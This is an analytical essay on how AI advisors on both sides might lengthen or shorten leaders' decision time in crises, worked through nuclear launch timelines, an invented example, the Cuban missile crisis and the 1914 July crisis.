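# Decision time in international crises when both sides consult AI advisors

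## What determines how long leaders have to decide in a crisis?

*International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007), a catalogue of international crises, defines a crisis as a situation in which a state's leaders see a threat to basic values, a high probability of military hostilities and limited time to respond. How much time they have depends on how fast both sides can gather information, make sense of it and act, and artificial intelligence could speed up all three. An AI advisor analyses a situation and recommends options to a leader, who still decides. If one government can have such an advisor, its rival probably can too, and it is unclear whether leaders would then have more or less time to think.

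In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate how faster change could shorten the time leaders have to decide by imagining the scientific, technical and political developments of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis, the thirteen-day confrontation of October 1962 over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, would start in late 1928 and last 31 hours. President Kennedy would decide how to respond to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's ultimatum in 20 minutes. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have less than an hour to persuade the captain of his submarine, who wrongly believed that war had begun, not to launch a nuclear torpedo.

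If everything sped up equally, including people, history would run the same course, only faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point themselves, but faster technological progress does not make people think, talk or learn ten times faster. They therefore offer a second version, in which the century has its normal length and amount of technological change, but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Leaders would have less time to understand each new development and would face more pressure to act on it.

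MacAskill and Moorhouse think that superintelligent AI advisors might help significantly, but they still expect the speed of human brains and institutional schedules to limit good decisions. They cite the US drug regulator, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. They also expect some leaders to be slow to use AI advice because they are unfamiliar with it, distrust it or dislike what it recommends.

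This argument is incomplete when applied to crises, because it assumes a tenfold speedup and applies it to everything in the crisis at once. Better computers for analysts do not make ships sail faster, and a missile takes as long to cross the Arctic as it did in 1962. To see how AI would change the time available, one has to consider each part of that time separately.

### Weeks in some crises, minutes in others

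The crisis window is the time from the first warning to the last moment at which a leader's choice can still change the outcome. Even for decisions about nuclear weapons, it can last anywhere from a few minutes to days or weeks, according to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that the US Congress ordered, similarly distinguishes "constrained" windows of hours or a few days from "highly constrained" ones of minutes.

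When leaders have only minutes to decide, the limit comes from missile flight time. According to the Congressional Research Service, a long-range missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast might take half that. Firing nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before it lands is called launch on warning. A president who wanted to do this would have to complete every step within the flight time. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said the American system is "not designed to debate the decision."

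Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, gives a timetable for the Russian case, counting from the moment of launch:

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An American satellite detects the missile's hot plume |
| 4 | Early-warning teams must report how confident they are in the threat |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officials notify the president and dial advisors into a conference |
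| 9 to 10 | The head of US Strategic Command describes the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may consult others |
| 17 to 22 | The president gives the order and proves his identity; the Pentagon transmits the order; crews check it and prepare to launch |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

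The president gets seven of the thirty minutes and spends part of that time listening. Ten other senior officials and commanders should be on the conference call, along with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or his deputy, but Blair notes that some fail to join in time in exercises and real events.

### The time left over for thinking

Blair's timetable has a structure that slower crises share. Some of the window goes to finding out what is happening, and some goes to getting a decision out and carrying it through. Leaders can deliberate only in what remains. In symbols:

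**D = W − A − C**

W is the crisis window. A is the time for collection and analysis, including the time staff spend drafting options. C is the time for communication and execution, which means sending orders or messages and moving whatever has to move. D is deliberation time, the part of the window in which leaders can weigh the options. Because the formula subtracts C, W must end at the last moment when a completed action still matters, and leaders must choose before then.

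By Blair's figures, the window opens with the satellite's detection at minute 1 and closes at minute 27, when the last land-based missile must be out of its silo, so W = 26 minutes. Analysis and briefing take 9 minutes and execution takes 10, which leaves D = 26 − 9 − 10 = 7 minutes for the decision.

An AI advisor could add little time in this case. By the same sum, the president would have 16 minutes if the advisor cut analysis time to zero. That figure is still too high, because ground radars pick up the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15, and faster computing cannot help them detect a missile that is still below the horizon. If a submarine-launched missile arrives in 15 minutes, Blair's 19 minutes for analysis and execution exceed the flight time. D is then negative, so at this pace no order could take effect before impact.

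In slower crises, A can be much larger. Sherwin (2020) recounts that Kennedy learned at nine in the morning on 16 October 1962 what a U-2 spy plane had found over Cuba. A includes the time it had taken to fly the mission and read the film before then.

A, D and C overlap in practice. Chambers and colleagues split the American process into phases that roughly match them: assessing the situation, developing and evaluating courses of action, and directing the force. But they warn that leaders go back and forth between phases, asking for more information once they see the options and for other options once they have the information, and that they do so most when they have time to spare. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, likewise list five official functions of the American nuclear command system and add that these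 will blur together in a crisis. So leaders also use some of the hours in A to think, as a president does while waiting a day for photographs. The formula helps show where time would be gained or lost, but it does not measure how well anyone uses that time.

More time to deliberate also doesn't always help the side that has it. Chambers and colleagues explain that a short window can lead a president to act on a false warning or a misreading, or to fail to act in time when acting would have helped. They therefore treat relief from time pressure as a means to better decisions, not as a goal in itself.

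### What sets the window

Physical processes set some deadlines, such as when a missile will land, when ships will reach a blockade line, or when a rival's new missile base will become operational. An AI advisor may estimate these times more accurately, but it cannot delay them.

Which physical deadline matters, however, depends on the forces a country owns. A country with a secure second-strike force, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate after absorbing an attack, need not hurry. Missile submarines at sea are the standard example. Land-based missiles in silos lack this security because, as Chambers and colleagues explain, the United States can see an attack on them coming but cannot move them out of danger. A president who had only silo missiles would have minutes to decide. With submarines on patrol, he can let the deadline for launching the silo missiles pass and still retaliate hours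 or days later. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that American policy allows a president to "ride out" an attack in this way, which leaves more time to understand events and lowers the risk of retaliating against a false alarm. If the alarm were true, however, the consequences of waiting would be catastrophic.

Secure forces also support crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears war. Hermann's *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969) suggested that crises might affect the international system less because both superpowers could strike back after a first attack.

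Analysts disagree about how far secure forces free a president from having to decide quickly in practice. Chambers and colleagues say that administrations of both parties have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning, and that the pressure to use it would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service reply that prompt launch was the preeminent option during the Cold War and shaped the command system. There was unease inside government as early as the Carter administration, when a critique later released by the National Security Archive (2019) accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but objected that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." The command system and the policy conflict on this point, and how long a leader actually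 has depends on which prevails in the crisis.

Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, warns that if AI could reliably locate submerged submarines and mobile missile launchers, states would lose confidence in their ability to retaliate. Their leaders would then have less time to decide in every crisis, however good their AI advisors were.

The rival's ability to act sets other deadlines. Each side in a conflict repeatedly observes, interprets, decides and acts, and a leader's choice may lose its value once the other side completes its next cycle. Chambers and colleagues give the example of North Korea preparing to send nuclear-armed missile launchers out of their garrison to dispersed sites. A strike on the launchers would be far more effective before they leave, so the time to decide runs out when North Korea's leaders order them out. Often there is no exact deadline, and the risk of waiting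 grows over time. After an enemy's limited use of nuclear weapons, Chambers and colleagues expect pressure to respond within hours or a few days, because the enemy may strike again, dig in on captured ground or wait for allied support to crumble.

A faster rival can close such windows sooner. In the extreme case, it analyzes or responds at machine speed, which is too fast for people to review each step. Whether it would move earlier depends on what it gains by moving first.

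Decision time also depends on how long a discovery stays secret, because secrecy lets leaders argue about it without the public, the opposition or the rival demanding an answer. In 1962 Kennedy's advisers debated in secret before the six days of public alarm recalled in Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis*. Writing in The Boston Globe in the Soviet era, Graham Allison, a political scientist known for his work on that crisis, reported that he had discussed with national security advisers of subsequent administrations how long a president could expect to keep a comparable secret. He knew of nobody who expected it to last beyond 48 hours, though this was an informal poll about the press of his day. The crisis continues after a leak, but leaders can find it harder to change their minds.

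Leaders act on the time they believe they have to decide, so a president who wrongly thinks he has three days will plan for three days. Hermann made the general point that decision-makers respond to the situation as they interpret it, even if an all-knowing observer would see it differently.

### A worked example

The following crisis and all its numbers are invented. A government learns that its rival is building a missile base on a disputed island and that the base will be ready in six days, so W = 144 hours. The government's analysts need 36 hours to confirm what they are looking at and draft options. Consulting allies, delivering a message to the rival and moving ships into place takes another 24 hours. That leaves the leader and her cabinet 144 − 36 − 24 = 84 hours to deliberate.

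If the government gets an AI advisor that does the analysts' work in 4 hours and nothing else changes, deliberation time rises to 116 hours, almost five days. But if the rival's own AI advisor helps its planners reorganise the work so that the base is ready in three days, W falls to 72 hours and the cabinet has 44 hours to deliberate.

| Invented case | W | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI on either side | 144 | 36 | 24 | 84 |
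| Faster analysis, same window | 144 | 4 | 24 | 116 |
| Faster analysis, window halved | 72 | 4 | 24 | 44 |
| Break-even | 112 | 4 | 24 | 84 |

With C unchanged, deliberation time grows only if the hours saved on analysis exceed the hours lost from the window. Here the advisor saves 32 hours, so the cabinet breaks even if the window shrinks by 32 hours, or 22 per cent, to 112 hours. Any shorter window leaves it less time to deliberate than it had without AI.

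An advisor cannot save more hours than the analysts were using, which in this crisis was 36, and it already saves nearly that many. The loss from a shorter window can be as large as the whole window. If the analysts had needed only 12 hours, cutting their work to 4 would save 8, and shortening the window by 6 per cent would cancel that gain. AI advisors can therefore help most in crises where finding out what is going on takes up much of the available time.

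An AI advisor can also be more useful when the window is very short. In the invented crisis, analysis and execution take 60 hours without AI and 28 with it. If the deadline were Allison's 48 hours, a third of the original window, a cabinet without AI would have to act before its staff had finished, while a cabinet with AI would have 20 hours left for debate. This advantage depends on the rival's own AI not shortening the window further.

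Both governments can do this calculation, each using its own window, which depends partly on how fast the other side can move. For either government, the answer depends on whether A or W changes more when both have AI advisors.

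## What did thirteen days make possible in the Cuban missile crisis?

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in western Cuba. President Kennedy learned of them two days later, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Over those thirteen days, Kennedy went from favouring an air strike to ordering a naval blockade, and he ended the crisis with a private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Analysts had read the photographs in less than two days, and most of the time after that went to argument and waiting. It is less clear that an AI advisor could have shortened the argument and waiting, or that shortening them would have helped.

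### The secret week

Late on the morning of 16 October, CIA experts showed the photographs to a group of senior officials that President Kennedy later named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, wrote the best-known account from inside the room, *Thirteen Days: A Memoir of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He admits that he saw only what looked like a cleared field and had to take the experts' word for the rest. Most of the group thought an air strike was the only possible course. According to Naftali and Zelikow in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the first meeting ended with the Pentagon studying a quick air strike that an invasion might follow.

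Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, suggested a blockade the same day. He argued that it would put limited pressure on Moscow and that Washington could increase the pressure later. He also reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought it impractical to bomb only the missile sites. An attack would have to cover every military installation in Cuba and would eventually lead to an invasion. Supporters of an attack had good objections to a blockade. It would not remove the missiles already in Cuba or stop work on the sites, and the Soviet Union might blockade West Berlin in return. On Wednesday new photographs showed at least sixteen missiles, and military experts thought they could be operational within a week.

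ExComm had the option of a blockade from the first day but took four more days to settle on it. By Thursday night most members favoured it. They went to the White House to tell the president, but his questions broke up the majority. Some people who had arrived supporting an air attack left supporting no action, and the president sent the group back to work.

On Friday Kennedy's advisers split into groups. Each group wrote a plan, starting with the president's speech to the nation and trying to anticipate what could go wrong afterwards. The groups then exchanged papers, criticised them and handed them back for answers. The blockade group produced a legal justification, an agenda for a meeting of the Organization of American States, procedures for stopping ships and a statement of when the navy could use force. This work turned the blockade from a suggestion made on Tuesday into a plan the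 president could order.

Kennedy chose the blockade on Saturday, 20 October. The next morning he asked the head of Tactical Air Command what a large air strike could achieve, and the general said it would destroy only 90 to 95 per cent of the missiles (Morgan, 2023, *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*). Officials used the remaining time to prepare allies and the legal case. On Monday evening Kennedy announced the blockade on television and called it a quarantine.

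Keeping the week's discussions secret took some effort. Kennedy went on with his campaign trips, and on Thursday night ten people squeezed into one car because a line of limousines outside the White House would have looked suspicious. That same day Kennedy received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who assured him that Moscow would never supply Cuba with offensive weapons. Kennedy did not reveal what he knew, because he had not yet decided what to do and feared that telling Gromyko would give the Soviets the initiative.

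### Two letters and a private offer

The blockade was meant to give Khrushchev time as well, and Kennedy kept giving him more. On Tuesday evening the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, pointed out that a line 800 miles out would bring the first interception within hours, and asked why the Russians should not have longer to think. Kennedy moved the line to 500 miles. Later he let a Soviet tanker, the Bucharest, through over the objections of many of his advisers. For the first boarding he picked a Lebanese-registered ship, so that the Soviets would not have to respond to an insult to their flag.

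Khrushchev needed less time for his first retreat than Washington knew. Robert Kennedy describes ExComm on Wednesday morning, 24 October, expecting a clash at the quarantine line until it heard that Soviet ships had stopped. But in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Dobbs (2008) found from American and Soviet records that Khrushchev had turned his missile-carrying ships around more than 24 hours earlier. When President Kennedy thought an interception was imminent, the American and Soviet ships were over 500 miles apart.

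On Friday evening, 26 October, a long, emotional letter arrived from Khrushchev, offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States lifted the blockade and promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday morning a second, more formal letter added a demand that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Robert Kennedy believed the Soviet foreign ministry had written the second letter, but according to Morgan, historians now agree that Khrushchev wrote both. After sending the first, Khrushchev read a translation of a column in which the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed exchanging the Jupiters for the missiles in Cuba, and he decided he could ask for more.

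On 20 October Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, proposed to ExComm that the United States give up its Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and its naval base at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba. Several members reacted angrily. Kennedy turned him down, although he considered the Jupiters obsolete and had wanted them out for some time. A week later, on 27 October, Kennedy favoured a missile trade, but most of ExComm still opposed it.

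President Kennedy's formal reply therefore offered only the promise not to invade Cuba. After the meeting he told a few trusted advisers that he would also secretly promise to remove the Jupiters within four or five months. At 7:45 that evening his brother Robert passed this on to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and asked for an answer by the next day. By his own account, Robert Kennedy refused to call it a trade and said only that the missiles would be gone soon after the crisis. Khrushchev and his colleagues accepted on Sunday morning.

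The terms that ended the crisis came together on its eleventh and twelfth days. Before then, Khrushchev had not offered to withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy had not been willing to give up the Jupiters. If the United States had attacked in the first week, neither man would have made these concessions.

### Would a decision within a day have been worse?

Robert Kennedy thought that both time and secrecy mattered. He believed that if ExComm's deliberations had become public, or if it had had to decide in twenty-four hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks."

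President Kennedy had said much the same in a television interview in December 1962. According to the transcript published by the American Presidency Project, he said that if he and his advisers had had to act in the first 24 hours, they would probably not have chosen "as prudently as we finally did."

Both John and Robert Kennedy had an interest in making the decision look careful. Robert drafted his memoir to help his campaign for president, Morgan notes, and President Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, edited it heavily. The president had recorded the meetings, and historians have since compared the recordings with the memoir.

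Robert Kennedy improved his own part in his memoir, where he supports the blockade early and argues against a surprise attack on a small country. The historian Mark White went through the transcripts and minutes day by day and found that on 16 October Kennedy argued for an invasion. He also wondered aloud about staging an incident to justify one ("sink the Maine again or something"), a reference to the American warship whose loss preceded the war with Spain in 1898. George Ball, the under secretary of state, was the first in these meetings to compare an attack on Cuba to Pearl Harbor. Robert Kennedy took up the comparison two days later and credited Ball. He took credit himself for the idea of answering Khrushchev's first letter and ignoring the second, but at least three other advisers had recommended something similar that morning before he spoke.

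The History News Network article *Was Robert Kennedy Really the Dove…?* goes further and concludes that his hawkish views never really changed. It quotes him saying on 19 October that facing the Soviet threat and eliminating it now would be better for future generations. White quotes him at ExComm the same day, arguing passionately against a surprise attack. White's conclusion that he moved back and forth accounts for both statements, and Dobbs also describes him as veering between the two camps.

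These corrections make the memoir less reliable about who deserves the credit, but they support what Robert Kennedy wrote about time. On the first evening, a Tuesday, he wanted an invasion, and three days later he was pleading for a blockade. The president had at first favoured an air strike. If ExComm had decided that Tuesday night, two of the people who later did most to prevent an attack would probably have supported one.

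The leaders of Congress provide a rough comparison, because they heard the news only on Monday, shortly before the broadcast. Several of them called the blockade too weak and demanded military action. Kennedy remarked that they had reacted much as ExComm had on its first day, and he later guessed that five days of study would have changed their minds. He may have been wrong, since the Joint Chiefs had those days too and still wanted to attack afterwards. Even on 28 October, after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles, one senior military adviser suggested attacking the next day.

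More time did not always make people more cautious. On 25 October, with the blockade in place, Robert Kennedy suggested that it might be better to bomb the missile sites after giving the Soviet personnel ten minutes' warning. According to Morgan's summary of his study of the recorded conversations, the sociologist David Gibson found that ExComm reached agreement partly by no longer discussing some risks, such as having to bomb working missiles if the blockade failed. Dobbs describes the long meeting of 27 October as "government by exhaustion."

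Facts that neither Kennedy brother knew in 1962 make their judgement look better. Besides the long-range missiles, the Soviet Union had sent about a hundred tactical nuclear warheads (98 by Dobbs's count, 104 by Morgan's) to Cuba for use against an invading force. Most of the warheads on the island had arrived by 10 October, before the U-2 flight. Morgan thinks Soviet troops would probably have used some of the tactical warheads against a landing, and that an American nuclear response would probably have followed. American officials first heard about the tactical warheads at a conference in Havana in 1992.

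The twenty-four-hour argument has a weakness, because a decision within a day would not have meant an attack within a day. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told ExComm that an invasion would take at least seven days to organise, and McNamara expected the planned bombing campaign to be ready on 23 October. Kennedy could have decided on the 17th to bomb and changed his mind before the aircraft took off. A hasty first choice would have been dangerous only if he had stuck to it. He might have, since he would have had less reason to look for alternatives while the forces prepared, but the brothers' statements do not show whether he would have.

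### What the extra days risked

While ExComm argued, Soviet crews kept building the missile sites. On the night of 25 October, photographs showed the work moving extraordinarily fast. The next day Kennedy told his advisers that an American invasion force would have to fight its way to missiles already pointing at the United States, which the Soviets might fire as soon as fighting began. An air strike in the first week would have met fewer missiles ready for use.

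The longer both sides stayed on alert, the more chances there were for an accident. Several came close together near the end:

- **The U-2 over Cuba.** On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Khrushchev had forbidden this. The crew feared that Anderson's photographs would help an invasion, and a deputy commander gave permission while his superior was out.
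- **The U-2 over the Soviet Union.** On the same day Captain Charles Maultsby, flying to the North Pole to collect air samples, lost his way in the northern lights and strayed over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off over the Bering Strait. By Dobbs's reconstruction, an hour and a half passed before air force commanders told McNamara.
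- **The submarine B-59.** American warships dropped small practice charges to make the submarine surface. The navy had drawn up a code of signals and passed it to Moscow, but there is no evidence that the captains received it.

In Morgan's revised account, the captain of the submarine B-59, Valentin Savitsky, had already surfaced when an American plane shone searchlights and fired warning shots. Thinking he was under attack, he shouted that he would dive and launch his nuclear torpedo. An officer with an armful of signalling equipment was blocking the ladder, which gave Vasili Arkhipov time to convince Savitsky that the Americans were only signalling. Morgan thinks the submarine was further from a launch than earlier accounts suggested.

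Kennedy also had to stop his own side from responding to Anderson's death. ExComm had agreed days before that American planes would, with the president's permission, destroy any site that shot down a U-2. Now almost everyone wanted to attack the next morning. Kennedy asked for proof that the plane had been shot down, then decided to wait and try diplomacy again.

If every day on alert carries some chance of an accident like these, a five-day crisis would have been safer than a thirteen-day one, provided it ended in a settlement. An invasion would have exposed American troops to the tactical warheads. In principle, Kennedy could have offered to trade the Jupiters on 20 October, when Stevenson proposed it, and spared both countries another week of danger.

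Khrushchev probably would not have accepted so soon. Morgan thinks the unauthorised shootdown helped persuade him to close the deal, along with a message from Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, urging a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. Kennedy planned to begin air strikes and an invasion on 29 or 30 October if Khrushchev refused. The accidents that made the last weekend so dangerous also seem to have made both men more willing to settle.

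### The same crisis with AI advisors on both sides

Suppose that Kennedy and Khrushchev had each had a capable and loyal AI advisor. Not every delay would have shrunk, as it does in the thought experiment that runs history ten times faster. The main ones were these:

| Delay | Length | What took the time | What AI could have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First missiles reach Cuba; a U-2 photographs them | 4 to 5 weeks | Collection: a pause in flights, doubts about agents' reports, cloud | Possibly weeks |
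| U-2 flight; Kennedy hears the result | 2 days | Analysis: developing and reading film | Less than 2 days |
| Kennedy hears; he chooses the blockade | 4 days | Persuasion and planning | Some of the planning |
| He chooses it; the blockade begins | Almost 4 days | Execution: allies, legal preparation, ships | Little |
| Khrushchev sends his first letter; Washington has it | About half a day | Communication: translation, coding, transmission | Some hours |
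| Robert Kennedy makes the private offer; Khrushchev accepts | About 14 hours | Communication and reflection | Little |

Photo interpretation is the most obvious job for an AI advisor, and there was a lot of it during the crisis. By 24 October, a single day's flights produced more than twenty-five miles of film. But faster analysis of the first photographs could have saved less than two days. On 17 October experts warned that the missiles might be ready within a week, which put the deadline at about 24 October, ten days after the U-2 flight that took them. Kennedy had eight of those days, and with instant analysis he would have had ten. If Khrushchev's AI advisor had helped Soviet engineers finish the sites two days sooner, Kennedy would still have had only eight.

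### Earlier detection

The United States might have had far more than thirteen days if it had photographed the missiles sooner. Morgan dates the arrival of the first missiles to 9 September and the start of work near San Cristobal to as early as 15 September, so a flight that day might have found them 29 days earlier. He argues that earlier discovery would have left more time for diplomacy. But on 10 September senior officials stopped sending U-2s over the middle of the island, shortly after one had strayed into Soviet airspace and China had shot down another, flown by Taiwan. For five weeks, flights went only along the edge of Cuba and found nothing.

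American intelligence already had clues that an AI advisor could have put together. On the night of 19 September, a CIA informant watched a Soviet ship unload rockets more than 65 feet long. Analysts thought he had probably seen anti-aircraft missiles, although Dobbs points out that those were only half that length. An official estimate issued that day had concluded that putting nuclear missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet policy. The estimate did not take into account a January 1961 CIA report that the Soviet Union had secretly stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany two years before. A system that compared the informant's description with known missile sizes and searched the agency's files for precedents might well have raised the alarm in September.

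A warning from an AI might not have persuaded officials to send a plane, because they had stopped the flights for fear of losing another U-2. Even after they approved a flight over the island, cloud delayed it for several days. Earlier photographs would also have shown less. According to Robert Kennedy, a review after the crisis concluded that even the mid-October films would not have convinced the rest of the world that the missiles were there. Finding the sites in September would have given President Kennedy more time to deliberate in private, but he might have had to wait for better pictures before acting in public.

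### Messages and persuasion

Khrushchev's first letter is usually said to have taken about half a day to reach Washington, and slow messages like this led the two governments to set up a hotline the following year. Faster translation and coding might have mattered more than faster photo analysis. If the letter had arrived on Friday morning, Kennedy could have replied before Khrushchev also demanded the removal of the Jupiters and before Anderson took off. But he might not have replied at once. When the letter did arrive, ExComm discussed it late on Friday night and left the answer until Saturday. Khrushchev broadcast his second letter on Radio Moscow, which was quick but made his demand about the Jupiters public.

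Better information would have helped at sea too. Dobbs reports that overloaded circuits delayed the navy's emergency messages by four hours and other urgent messages by six or seven. An AI advisor that combined ship positions as they came in could have shown Kennedy on Wednesday morning that the missile ships had already turned back, but only if the reports had reached it in time. He would then have had one less reason to fear an immediate clash.

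Persuasion is harder to speed up than planning. An AI advisor could have drafted Friday's plans on Tuesday afternoon, worked out at once how many missiles an air strike would miss, and listed the blockade and a missile trade among the options. But ExComm's members needed time to change their minds about arguments they had already heard. On Tuesday, the first day, McNamara proposed the blockade and Ball compared an attack to Pearl Harbor. Robert Kennedy heard both and still wanted an invasion. He later wrote that ExComm spent more of its first five days on the morality of a surprise attack than on any other single question.

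An AI advisor could also have pushed Kennedy toward a strike. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* suggests that an AI system trained on the doctrine of 1962 might have chosen to destroy the missiles before they became operational, though it allows that a very good one might have advised restraint. That article discusses a system with the power to decide, whereas Kennedy could have overruled an advisor as he overruled the Joint Chiefs. Even so, if a trusted system had agreed on Tuesday with nearly everyone in the room, he would have found it harder to keep the question open until Saturday.

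### What Moscow's advisor might have done

Gromyko told Khrushchev that missiles in Cuba would cause a political explosion in the United States, but Khrushchev sent them anyway. He never consulted his assistant Oleg Troyanovsky, who had grown up in America and expected a hostile reaction. An AI advisor might have given him the same warning as Gromyko and had as little effect.

An AI advisor could have helped the Soviet Union hide the missiles. Soviet troops began to camouflage the sites only around 23 October, a delay that Robert Kennedy could not explain. With better planning, they might have camouflaged them from the start, and President Kennedy might have discovered the missiles later, when more of them were ready to fire.

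Moscow's AI advisor could also have cut short the week in which Kennedy deliberated in secret. Kennedy kept his discovery from Gromyko, but he could not hide everything his armed forces did. On Saturday, 20 October, American forces around the world went on alert, and that night an armoured division began moving from Texas to Georgia. An AI system that tracked troop movements and officials' schedules might have worked out what Washington had found, perhaps before the alert. Khrushchev could then have announced the missiles himself and put Kennedy under public pressure to respond. Robert Kennedy thought publicity, like a one-day deadline, would have led to a riskier choice.

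### The warheads nobody had found

Faster analysis would not by itself have revealed the tactical warheads. American planes had photographed some of the launchers, but these could also fire conventional weapons, and no photograph showed the warheads. The planes had repeatedly photographed the two bunkers that Dobbs identifies as the main storage sites for nuclear warheads. The CIA ruled them out because each had a single security fence, while similar sites in the Soviet Union had several. An AI system trained on those Soviet sites could easily have made the same mistake sooner.

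Even without knowing where the warheads were, an AI advisor might have asked what would happen if the launchers were nuclear. On 26 October John McCone, the director of the CIA, showed Kennedy a photograph of one and told him that it could carry a nuclear warhead. Nobody followed this up, according to Morgan, and the Joint Chiefs kept recommending an invasion without taking it into account. If an AI advisor had raised the question, Kennedy would have had to decide how much weight to give a danger that nobody could confirm. McNamara estimated at the time that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet technicians in Cuba, when there were actually about 43,000 Soviet troops.

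## Do leaders with less time choose worse in other crises?

The crisis that led to the First World War lasted almost three times as long as the Cuban missile crisis. It began on 28 June 1914 with the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and Britain entered the war 37 days later. Austria-Hungary took 25 days to send Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour deadline. Most of the great powers' decisions to mobilise and fight came in the last week. It is not obvious why 37 days were too few to avoid war when 13 were enough in 1962.

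### Five weeks in 1914

In *The 1914 Case*, the political scientist Ole Holsti (1965) studied what leaders wrote in the published diplomatic documents of Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain. He used content analysis, which means counting particular kinds of statement in a body of text. He predicted that as stress rose, leaders would mention time more often, think less about the distant future, and see fewer options for themselves and more for their adversaries.

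To test the first prediction, Holsti divided the crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal volumes of documents, so the early periods lasted longer than the late ones. He ranked the periods by how often leaders treated time as a factor in a decision, then checked whether the periods from 29 July to 4 August ranked above those from 27 June to 28 July. The coders' reliability was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement.

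*The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (George, 1986) quotes Holsti's later summary of the results. Time pressure mattered more and more to the leaders, and they concentrated on the immediate consequences of their actions. They saw few options for themselves and their allies, and fewer as the days passed, but thought their adversaries were fairly free to choose. Holsti concluded that this made them feel less responsible for what followed. Kaiser Wilhelm II, for example, told Tsar Nicholas II that the Tsar could still avert disaster.

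Europe's leaders had few options in 1914 because their general staffs had prepared few plans. Russia's generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. When the Kaiser asked at the last minute to attack only in the east, his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise an army of a million men. Kennedy's advisers took a few days to turn the blockade into a workable plan, but Europe's leaders asked for alternatives when they had only hours left.

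Some officials also made sure that nobody could use the remaining hours to reconsider. After helping to persuade the Tsar to order general mobilisation, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the general in charge to give his orders, smash his telephone and disappear for the rest of the day. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff ordered mobilisation a day early in case his emperor changed his mind.

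Holsti's counts cannot show that time pressure caused the war. Leaders may have written about urgency for effect, although he found that their most private papers, such as the Kaiser's marginal notes on telegrams, did not differ much from the rest. It is harder to rule out that leaders wrote about urgency more because they saw their situation accurately, since by late July they were running out of time and options. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that war was already likely when the archduke died and that the constraints on leaders tightened as the crisis went on.

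According to Herwig, in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, small groups of men in each capital deliberately chose war to achieve their ends. Holsti himself cited an older study by Theodore Abel (1941), who found that governments decide to fight long before the fighting starts and only after weighing their chances. If that is what happened in 1914, an extra month would have given Vienna and Berlin more time to prepare for war.

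Holsti later compared 1914 with the Cuban missile crisis and found strong evidence that leaders become more preoccupied with time during an intense crisis, as reported in Paul's *Time Pressure and War Initiation* (1995). Only one of the two crises ended in war, so feeling hurried is not enough to cause a war. In *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, Winter (2003) looked for a difference between the two crises in how each side reported the other's words. In 1914, British and German newspapers and diplomats exaggerated the other side's interest in power and played down their own, which made the threat seem greater. Winter contrasts this with American and Soviet newspapers in 1962.

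Much of the hurry in 1914 came from leaders' growing belief, in the last week, that their enemies could cripple them with a sudden blow and meant to. Holsti notes that no state could have done so. He concludes that the ability to wait helps only if leaders expect to gain more by waiting than by acting at once, and believe that their rivals feel the same way.

### Faster news by telegraph

In 1914 all the great powers had telegraphs and telephones, much as both sides in a future crisis might have AI advisors. The historian Stephen Kern, quoted in *Diplomacy by WhatsApp*, thought diplomats could not cope with the volume and speed of the messages. Holsti also found that communication increased vastly as the crisis worsened.

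In *Under the Wire*, Nickles (2003) traces the telegraph's effects on diplomacy through the War of 1812, the Trent affair of 1861 and the Zimmermann telegram of 1917. According to the publisher's summary, he concludes that faster disputes tended to make statesmen's decisions more emotional, and that public opinion often pushed toward war when a crisis developed quickly.

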